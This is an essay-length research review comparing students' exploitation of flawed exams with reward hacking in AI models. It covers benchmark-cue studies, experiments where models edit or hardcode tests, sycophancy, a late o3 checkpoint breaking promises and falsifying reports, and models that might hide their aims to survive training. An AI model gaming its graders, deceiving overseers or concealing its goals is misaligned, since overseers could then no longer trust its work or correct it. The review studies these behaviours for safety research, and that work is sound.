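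Some of this gain comes from having options to check an answer against, rather than from flaws in the items. A model that has made a small mistake can find that its answer isn't listed and choose the nearest option. Reasoning models did this in about 23% of the cases where they were right with the options and wrong without them. A model can also substitute each option into an equation, which works even on a flawless item.

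Another version of the test included "none of the above" in every item, replacing the correct answer in a quarter of the four-option items and a wrong answer in the rest. With the questions hidden, the reasoning models' lead over the others fell from 12.63 points to 5.29. However, the reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the others, and their written reasoning suggests that they took the items for trick questions. Part of the fall may therefore come from choosing "none of the above" too often rather than from losing useful cues.

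Harder distractors did not reliably solve the problem. MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, has four options per item. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten and is meant to have harder distractors. After adjusting for the number of options, Raman and colleagues found that most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options alone than from MMLU's. But reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options alone than other models did from MMLU's. Convergence could be one reason, since a distractor written to resemble the key can also point to it, but this comparison doesn't show which cues the models used.

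A model can score well from the answer options alone without relying on shallow cues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from 1,000 items in each of three benchmarks. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions where random guessing would get about 25%. Letting the models reason first improved their scores in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little.

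The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC items by strategy. Models sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Powers and Leung's students similarly worked out what a missing reading passage was about.

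One ARC item shows how a shallow cue can lead a model to the right answer. The item asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, with the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, "car engine", because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove" as the correct answer, the model chose "glass bottle" as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

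Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues found that another model could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. The reasoning was therefore consistent with the choice, but it may not have led to it. Some models may also have seen the test items during training. The prompt told the models to use any strategy they needed, so the results show what they can do with the options alone, which may differ from what they do when they also see the question.

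In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had AI judges check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 item-writing rules that educators use. Benchmarks based on student exams had far fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or software. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense with model-generated options, the average item broke 44% of the rules.

The project counted an item as having a shortcut only if models could find the key from the options without also working out what the question was. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, models found the key from the options alone in 83% of items, but only 6% of items had a shortcut by this definition.

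Writing flaws seem to have lowered models' scores more often than they raised them. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. They scored 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them. Dropping the items with two or more writing flaws moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, a bigger change than dropping the same number at random. As in Downing's study of medical students, the flawed and sound items were different questions, so subject matter could explain some of the gap. Even the best single AI judge agreed with human raters about writing flaws only 82% of the time, and always answering "no flaw" would have agreed 74% of the time.

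Repairing a benchmark can introduce new flaws, as it did when a language model wrote extra distractors for MMLU-Pro. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with distractors that were actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change".

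These three projects measure how well models can exploit a test, much as Gibb's history items did for students. They don't establish whether models learned to do this from training with flawed graders, or whether a model would abandon a right answer to score better with one.

### Transfer from one task to another

A model can reuse an exploit only where the new grader has a matching weakness. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward hacks partly on this basis in HackBench, a collection of 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research. General hacks apply whatever the agent is studying. They include inventing results, leaving out unfavourable ones and altering the code that scores the agent's work.

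Task-specific hacks depend on how a particular task is measured. One agent forced its predictions into equal proportions across categories because the test set contained equal numbers of each. On another task, which measured how fast a language model could produce text, an agent returned meaningless filler and raised the measured speed by nearly half.

This distinction resembles the one between shared and idiosyncratic flaws, because a general hack relies on a weakness that many graders have. But a hack that would work on many tasks doesn't show that models carry it from one task to another. Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether AI monitors can find the few dishonest steps in a long record. A model inserted the hacks in 128 of the records, and only 41 contain hacks that the agents produced themselves, so the mix of types doesn't show which hacks are most common. In preliminary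 trials, agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it.

Better evidence of transfer comes from training a model on one kind of hack and testing it on another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied three faults: sycophancy, measured by whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed; needlessly long answers; and code gaming, in which a program passes its tests without solving the problem.

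Researchers trained a "hacker" model to get high scores from a fixed grader without being caught by an "auditor", a second model learning to recognise exploitation. Training the hacker on code gaming alone raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded it for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy alone raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. When the hacker trained on both faults and a third, sycophancy reached 68.9% and code gaming 59.7%.

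The baseline figures come from the model before any reinforcement learning. A fairer baseline would be a model that had the same amount of training on code with a sound grader, since reinforcement learning itself might make a model more likely to give in to users. The researchers also designed the hacker to look for exploits and hide them, whereas a model in ordinary training would find them only by chance. The experiment shows that hacking can spread between very different tasks, but not how often it would do so in ordinary training.

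It also leaves open whether shared grader errors caused the spread. To test this, researchers could train several models with the same amount of hacking but vary how many tasks had the same flaw. Beigi and colleagues varied which faults the hacker trained on, but not how much the graders' errors had in common.

They also found that an auditor trained on sycophancy could recognise exploits involving length fairly well, and vice versa. Given an exploit and a genuine answer, the auditor rated the exploit as more suspicious about 75% to 77% of the time. When either the training or the test involved code gaming, this fell to between 55% and 62%, not far above chance (50%). If similar grader errors drove the transfer, code gaming should have spread least to the other faults, but it spread most. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the hacker may respond to similarities that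 the auditor misses.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied transfer with a simpler task whose answers could be checked exactly. A model has to combine several numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. One file holds the puzzle and the model's answer, and another holds the test that decides the reward. Because the model can edit both files, it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or disabling the test. The researchers counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the test but failed a separate check against the original puzzle.

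Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, and fewer than 200 of these (1.2%) were hacks. This was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hack 80% to 90% of the time at their peak, though Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked. When the researchers removed the hacked examples before training Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero.

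They then tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after training on the examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

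On HumanEval, the models went beyond what they had learned on the puzzles by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs, which would then fail on other inputs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had picked up a disposition to exploit tests rather than a single technique. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning reduced Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which supports the view that training on hacks was responsible.

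The hacking rate could exaggerate the transfer somewhat because it counts only solutions that passed the visible tests, so it would also rise if training made a model worse at solving problems honestly. This can hardly explain the largest increase, from 4% to 41%. Without any extra hacking, the number of honest solutions would have to fall by about 94% to produce that increase. An AI judge decided which solutions were hacks, and its agreement with human raters ranged from moderate to substantial.

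All the puzzles had the same flaw, a test that the model could edit. HumanEval's flaw was different, but both tasks rewarded programs for passing tests that the model could see. This shared weakness could have helped hacking to spread, but the experiment had no comparison group whose puzzles each had a different flaw. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of hacked examples from 5% to 20% while keeping the total at 2,000. Models that saw more hacks generally began hacking sooner. This shows the effect of seeing a hack more often, not the effect of more graders sharing a flaw. The puzzles and HumanEval also both involved writing code, so the results don't show whether the habit would spread to essays or conversation.

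### Measuring reward-seeking with the grader gap

Counting a model's hacks can't show whether it is a reward-seeker, because it may hack from habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore measure reward-seeking separately in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper behind the odd-number example. They still expect models with sophisticated, wide-ranging hacks to be reward-seekers more often.

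Reward-seeking is hard to measure by telling a model in its prompt what the grader prefers and seeing whether it complies, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one trial, a model followed the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. Reading a model's reasoning is also unreliable, because a model can act on a belief it never writes down.

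The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, instead change what the model believes. For each belief, they generate about 4,600 documents that treat it as true, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, and train the model to predict their text. The documents describe what the grader prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

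One belief concerns two equally correct ways to build a list in the programming language Python, a compact expression called a comprehension and a longer construction called a for-loop. The researchers train two copies of the same model. The first learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the second learns the reverse. They then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often each uses comprehensions:

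*grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)*

R is how often the model's code has the feature f, here comprehensions. G is the grader and D is the other authority, here the users. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users instead would have a negative gap. A general tendency to use comprehensions would affect both copies and largely cancel out.

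The opposing authority is necessary because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader wants, and write comprehensions to please the users. The researchers saw this problem in early trials without an opposing authority. Models they had trained to please a particular authority changed their code by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version leaned slightly towards the grader. They note that the original model already favoured the grader and that the user version had learned its role least well.

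They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. For three features of coding style, they set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another, which took 36 trained copies for each checkpoint.

For this comparison, they measured the gap in log-odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds, as does a rise from 90% to about 96%. This scale makes changes comparable even when a model already uses a feature nearly all the time.

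The grader's advantage over each of the other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The rise was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including longer programming exercises. The researchers concluded that any improvement in later checkpoints' ability to absorb or remember the documents did not adequately explain the rise.

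A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in points |
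|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed its behavior little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

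The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by changing the test files. The table shows their average grader gap for comprehensions against all three other authorities.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
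| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned changing test files, so a habit of changing them can't directly explain why the models followed the grader's taste in coding style. The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood's researchers had already noticed was slower to learn reward-seeking and reasoned about it less openly. The documents may also have suited Kimi less well, because they described OpenAI's grader and leadership and Kimi is another company's model.

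Training on hacks may not have caused all of the increase in either model. Højmark and colleagues compared each hacker with its unmodified version, not with one given the same amount of reinforcement learning from a sound grader. The gap also grew during o3's training, which was not meant to teach hacking, so reinforcement learning might have widened it somewhat even without the hacks.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. A small gap in another model would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. The model might not be a reward-seeker, or it might have failed to apply what it had learned.

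Redwood's models fit the idea that a shared flaw can teach a model to pay attention to its grader, since the same trick worked on many of their training tasks. But Højmark and colleagues did not compare these models with models whose tasks each had a different flaw. For o3, they compared earlier and later stages of the same run, so they could not separate the effect of its graders' shared errors from that of more training.

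## How far the comparison from students to AI models holds

Experiments on AI models have not yet shown whether errors that many graders share teach a model to track its graders. The long experience with students could help to answer this, but only if each step of the following argument holds:

1. Grading flaws recur across tasks.
2. The learner meets enough varied tasks, with feedback, to find what the flaws have in common.
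3. A rule learned on some tasks works on others.
4. The rule earns reward that skill at the task does not earn as cheaply.
5. A learner with such rules comes to aim at the grader.

Research on students bears directly on the first four premises but offers much less support for the last, the one that worries AI safety researchers.

### Premise 1: flaws recur across tasks

Item writers share flaws because they face the same problems, such as having to defend the key but not the distractors. Flaws can recur across AI tasks for a more direct reason, which is that developers can use one grader for many tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) suggests that developers might only ever use a handful of kinds of reward function, such as sets of test cases and a fixed model that scores answers. Any fault in that scoring model affects every task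 it grades, much as each quirk of Pearson's essay scorer affected every candidate.

However, flaws can recur without favoring the same strategy each time. For example, choosing the most prevalent option helps when some AI models wrote the distractors and hurts when others did. A rule still helps on average if most graders err in the same direction, and a developer guarantees this by using one grader everywhere.

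### Premise 2: the learner can find the pattern

A model in training gets a score for every attempt, across far more tasks than a student ever sees. But training can strengthen only what the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the hacks that would have raised their reward. A model might also try a crude hack early on, lose reward for it, and never discover that a subtler version would have worked. Students miss opportunities too. Nearly half of the Edinburgh law students didn't pick up on their examiners' hints.

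In the number-puzzle experiment with editable tests, few models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, which supports this objection. But a small number of hacked examples was enough to get some of the others to start hacking, which suggests an answer to it. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for a model that has already seen exploits than for one that has to invent them.

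### Premise 3: the rule works elsewhere

Millman's students used cues about equally well in every school subject, and models that had learned to hack number puzzles also hacked ordinary programming problems. But skill with one cue is only partly related to skill with another, and a trick for comparing answer options is useless in an essay. A learner that has only narrow tricks can't use them on a new kind of flaw.

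Learning what each grader rewards can work in more situations than any fixed trick, but it requires information that university students often lack. An AI model may find the grading program in the same folder as its task. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that early and late versions of o3 searched for or opened the grader in up to a third of attempts. The rate could be much lower elsewhere, because those tests gave the models unusually good opportunities to do this.

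### Premise 4: the rule is cheaper than skill

Students usually gain only a few marks in 100 from cues in exam questions. If models gained as little from flaws in AI graders, training would only weakly favour exploiting them.

Grader flaws can raise a model's score much more than exam cues raise a student's, because an exam cue usually only narrows the options, whereas a model that rewrites the test gets full marks. Suppose a model can honestly solve 30% of its training tasks and can completely fool the grader on 20% of all its tasks. If the tasks with flawed grading are no easier or harder than the rest, exploiting them adds 20% of the missing 70 points, or 14 points. For a model that can solve 90% of the tasks, the same flaws add only two points. The gain therefore shrinks as a model learns its tasks and grows when developers move on to harder ones. Mallen and Shlegeris expect harder tasks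 to also be more difficult to grade well.

### Critical diversity in a toy model

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 online essay, puts practice, transfer and payoff into one mathematical model, which its author calls a toy. The toy model sorts an AI's attempts at a task into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on the result. In any other attempt it relies on "local skill", meaning habits that score well on that task without any thought of reward. The average reward is then:

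*expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L*

Here p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S is the average reward from such attempts, and L is the average reward from local skill. If p is 1%, S is 0.8 and L is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.503.

Training makes reward-seeking more common when S is greater than L. The strength of this effect is proportional to p × (1 − p) × (S − L), so it is weak while reward-seeking is rare. This product is about 0.003 in the example, and it would be 0.075, or 25 times as large, if p were 50%.

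Practice also improves S and L, and both can eventually reach the maximum reward. With p at 1%, local skill gets 99% of the practice. If L catches up with S while p is still small, the push toward reward-seeking disappears and the AI keeps relying on local skill. If p grows quickly enough, reward-seeking gets most of the practice and takes over. On a single task, this can happen if reward-seeking starts well ahead and local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking has no head start but improves fast enough to overtake local skill.

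Training on more tasks can make reward-seeking outpace local skills. Suppose each task's push towards reward-seeking carries over to every other task at a tenth of its strength, while local skills don't carry over at all. With 101 tasks, the push on each is 1 + (100 × 0.1), or 11 times what it would be with one task, but local skills improve no faster. The critical diversity is the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking outpaces local skills.

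Critical diversity is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The relationship is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplies the critical diversity by about the same factor. If it took 20 tasks for reward-seeking to win from a starting probability of 1%, and 200 from 0.1%, it would take about 2,000 from 0.01%.

The author also ran simulations in which tasks differed and skills transferred less between less similar tasks. Reward-seeking again increased with the number of tasks, provided that it received more reward than local skill on average at the start and transferred at least as well. The result depends mostly on these two assumptions, and nobody has measured whether they hold in a real training run. The author also considers it unrealistic to assume that practising local skill does nothing for reward-seeking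 skill, that transfer from different tasks adds up, and that every attempt is clearly of one kind or the other. The essay proposes testing the idea on language models that researchers have given a head start in reward-seeking.

Another problem, raised by a reader of the essay, is that the toy model ignores the effort each skill takes. A student who discovers that the examiner likes contract law must still learn contract law. If a reward-seeking AI also needs the local skill for each task, reasoning about reward is extra work that may not be worth doing.

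Each quantity in the toy model has a rough counterpart among students:

| Toy model | Students | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, p | How many already study their examiners | Five of 30 law students sought hints from staff |
| Head start, S − L | Marks from cues beyond those from knowledge | Usually a few in 100 |
| Speed of learning | Gain from a few hours of preparation | Large on two GRE item types, small on most others |
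| Transfer | Use of a skill on other tests | Wide across subjects, partial across cues, little studied across formats |
| Number of tasks | Number of different test makers | Dozens over a school career |

Narrow cue skills correspond to weak transfer in the toy model. If the carry-over in the earlier example were 1% instead of 10%, 101 tasks would only double the push towards reward-seeking. With such weak transfer and so few marks to gain, the model would predict that most students end up relying on knowledge.

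The match is loose, however, because a correlation between two cue skills shows whether the same students are good at both, while the toy model depends on how much practice with one improves the other. Smith's experiment comes closer to measuring this. In it, lessons in other test-taking skills did not fully substitute for a lesson on convergence.

### Premise 5: from rules to an aim

A learner could meet all the other conditions without ever aiming at its grader. In Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, training acts on "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Three very different kinds of AI could score equally well under this process:

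- A reward-seeker wants reward itself. It belongs to a broader family of "fitness-seekers", which want reward, influence after training, or something else that closely determines which patterns survive.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal, and tries to survive training because that will help it reach the goal.
- A "kludge" has many narrower motivations, such as passing tests on one kind of task and pleasing a scoring model on another, which together earn as much reward.

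Scores alone can't distinguish general motivations from habits. Mallen and Shlegeris expect general motivations to have an advantage when an AI meets a new task for which it has no suitable habit. If the AI can work out what would score well and acts on it, it earns reward, and training strengthens the general motivation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) similarly suggests that a single goal may grow stronger because training reinforces it in more situations.

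But Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that a kludge may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, because the AI then needs only one motivation for each. This is a problem for the argument from shared flaws, because if every grader prefers long answers, an AI can write long answers out of habit and never think about graders. Thinking about the grader helps when graders want different things and the learner can find out what each one wants, as the most successful Edinburgh students did. Evidence that flaws recur across tasks therefore supports the claim that exploits spread, but it may count against the claim that exploits lead to an aim of satisfying the grader.

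Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) presents a rival view of reward, arguing that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". Rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens the parts of it that recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away. The robot can become very good at this without any concept of reward.

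Language models differ from that robot because they have already learned about rewards, graders and AI training from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model occasionally reasons about graders, and this raises its score, training can make it do so more often. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), the strategies a model tries at the start can have an important effect on which solution it learns. Grader-tracking could therefore develop from ideas a model learned from text instead of from rules about particular flaws, and it would then have little to do with test-wiseness.

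In *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which stay the same when circumstances change, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts. Many of the stock phrases in AI models' writing look like reflexes, equivalent to a student's habit of always picking the longest option. AI judges probably rewarded these phrases on all kinds of tasks, and models keep using them with people who plainly dislike them.

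In the same essay, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in tests by the evaluator METR that it got no meaningful score, yet it hardly ever seems to cheat in nostalgebraist's own daily work. One reader replied that models regularly reward-hack in ordinary coding. Both accounts rest largely on personal experience with different kinds of work. Both agree that models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but they disagree mainly about how often this happens in everyday use. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting but not another.

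### Why generality is not enough

A reader of *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic probably generalises well and is not reward-seeking. This is a serious objection to any argument that infers grader-tracking from the fact that training favours general skills, because a skill that works across many tasks may simply be useful. If S in the toy model stood for the reward from careful reading, the same equations would predict that careful reading takes over once training is varied enough, which developers would welcome.

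Grader-tracking shows up as a change in behaviour when the grader changes but the task stays the same. Someone who can add gets the same sum whoever marks it. The model that gave 4 when a user asked for an odd number would presumably have given an odd one if the stray data had described a different grader. Researchers could test students in the same way by giving two groups the same question and telling each something different about the examiner. Gibb, Millman and Smith varied the cues or the lessons instead, so their results show what students could do with a flawed test, but not how far they would go to please a marker.

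### Skill without a motive

The skilled candidate in Rogers and Bateson's account uses cues when their knowledge isn't enough to answer a question. Such a student may love the subject and care about pleasing the examiner only enough to pass. Students who do chase marks usually have a reason outside the test, such as a degree or a job, whether or not they know any tricks. The Kansas students who valued grades above all else were responding to what the university rewarded, and nothing suggests that skill with cues made them value grades.

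In the human record, therefore, many people use cues and many aim for marks, but there is no evidence that using cues made anyone aim for marks. The nearest thing to a precedent is Millman, Bishop and Ebel's advice to answer as the test maker intended. A chemistry student who follows it may choose a simplified textbook statement over a more accurate one. This puts the grader's answer ahead of the truth, but only within an exam whose conventions everyone understands.

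The evidence from AI is more direct. A late version of o3 broke its promise far less often once it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represented easy-to-hack tasks differently from hard-to-hack ones, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had evidently been helping it score.

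These results support a modest reading of the fifth premise, that some models act on beliefs about their graders in some settings. They don't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. They also don't show that models came to behave this way by learning exploits across many tasks. The best evidence for that link is that the grader gap widened in Redwood's two hacking models, but neither was compared with a model trained for as long on sound graders.

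### Five differences and which way they cut

**Graded trials.** A student who sits 500 tests of 40 questions answers 20,000 questions, and a large training run can grade far more attempts than that. This strengthens the argument, because a learner with more trials can find patterns too faint for people to notice. For example, correct answers tend to be more common concepts than wrong ones. Students didn't use this pattern, although a simple program could.

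Feedback is stronger in AI training than in school. Many students get their marks late, with few comments, and may ignore them, whereas training acts on every score and changes the model directly. This makes any rule that raises the score easier to learn, but it also speeds up honest learning. In the toy model, a local skill that improves quickly can close the gap with reward-seeking before reward-seeking spreads, so stronger feedback supports the argument only if it helps reward-seeking more than honest learning.

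**The learner's own aims.** Students bring ambitions and interests to an exam, which can lead them to chase marks or to care about the subject. A model has no career that depends on its score, so it lacks the most common human reason for aiming at the grader, and this weakens the precedent. But an interest in the subject may keep a student from chasing marks, and a model has only whatever similar aims its earlier training gave it. Mallen and Shlegeris think the aims developers intend could have an advantage at the start if that training makes them prominent enough.

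Students know that an exam stands in for something else and that it ends when they hand in their papers. A model may have to guess whether anyone is grading it. Redwood Research suggests that a reward-seeking AI might behave in ordinary use as though it were still in training, because it can't rule that out. In that case the model would keep tracking graders in its ordinary work, whereas students seldom use exam tricks outside exams. If models can tell training from ordinary use, as nostalgebraist's experience suggests, they may do much less grader-tracking once training ends.

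**Changing graders.** Developers can repair a grader during training. Each repair stops some fixed habit from earning reward, but a learner that studies its grader can move on to the next weakness, as coaches did whenever Pearson updated its template detector. Repairs therefore favour grader-tracking over fixed habits. Developers can also reject or retrain a model they see chasing reward too openly, which discourages grader-tracking, although a model that hides its aim would survive.

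### Which exam remedies carry over

Most of the test designers' remedies have some counterpart for AI graders:

| Remedy for exams | Counterpart for AI graders | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Repair flawed items | Make the reward signal more accurate | Good work in some fields is hard to check |
| Place keys at random | Randomise features that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which an AI judge sees two answers | Someone has to notice the feature first |
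| Penalise wrong answers | Give more reward for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer | The grader counts a successful exploit as right |
| Drop item types that respond to coaching | Drop tasks on which reward rises but independent checks show no improvement | The model loses practice at useful work |
| Add audit items | Keep some high-quality checks out of training | They lose their value once training targets them |
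| Tell every candidate | Describe the reward honestly in the model's instructions | There are no other candidates to be fair to |

Disclosure is the practice whose purpose changes most between students and models. An exam board publishes advice so that no candidate has a private advantage, a reason that doesn't apply when only one model is being trained. Developers have a different reason to be open. In inoculation prompting, they change the training instructions to permit or request the behaviour the grader actually rewards. A model that exploits the grader is then following its instructions, so it is less likely to learn that ignoring them is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues note that the method is only a partial remedy and can still leave a model with undesirable behaviour in other settings.

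Audit items carry over well to AI models, but developers can misuse them more easily than exam boards can. When a school's students do badly on audit items, the exam board learns that the school has been teaching to the test. Developers whose model fails a check they kept out of training may be tempted to train the model until it passes. Redwood Research warns that this can produce a model that has the same kind of aim but is harder to catch, and that competition between companies adds to the temptation.

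Developers also have a check that exam boards lack, which Redwood calls an "honest test". They give an AI real control over its own reward in an isolated setting and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should do so if it believes the control is real, but it may suspect that the developers will step in and train the behaviour away.

The largest difference is in what fixing the test or grader achieves. Once an exam board stops making correct options longer than the others, a student who relied on length has to learn the subject. Much the same is true of a model that relies on a reflex when developers fix the grader. A grader-tracker can instead update its belief about what earns reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that such a model would adjust after very little training, or perhaps after reading a description of the new reward,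 if it trusted the description. Its work would improve quickly wherever the new grader was accurate, but it would still be trying to satisfy the grader and would have no reason to do well on anything the grader could not check.
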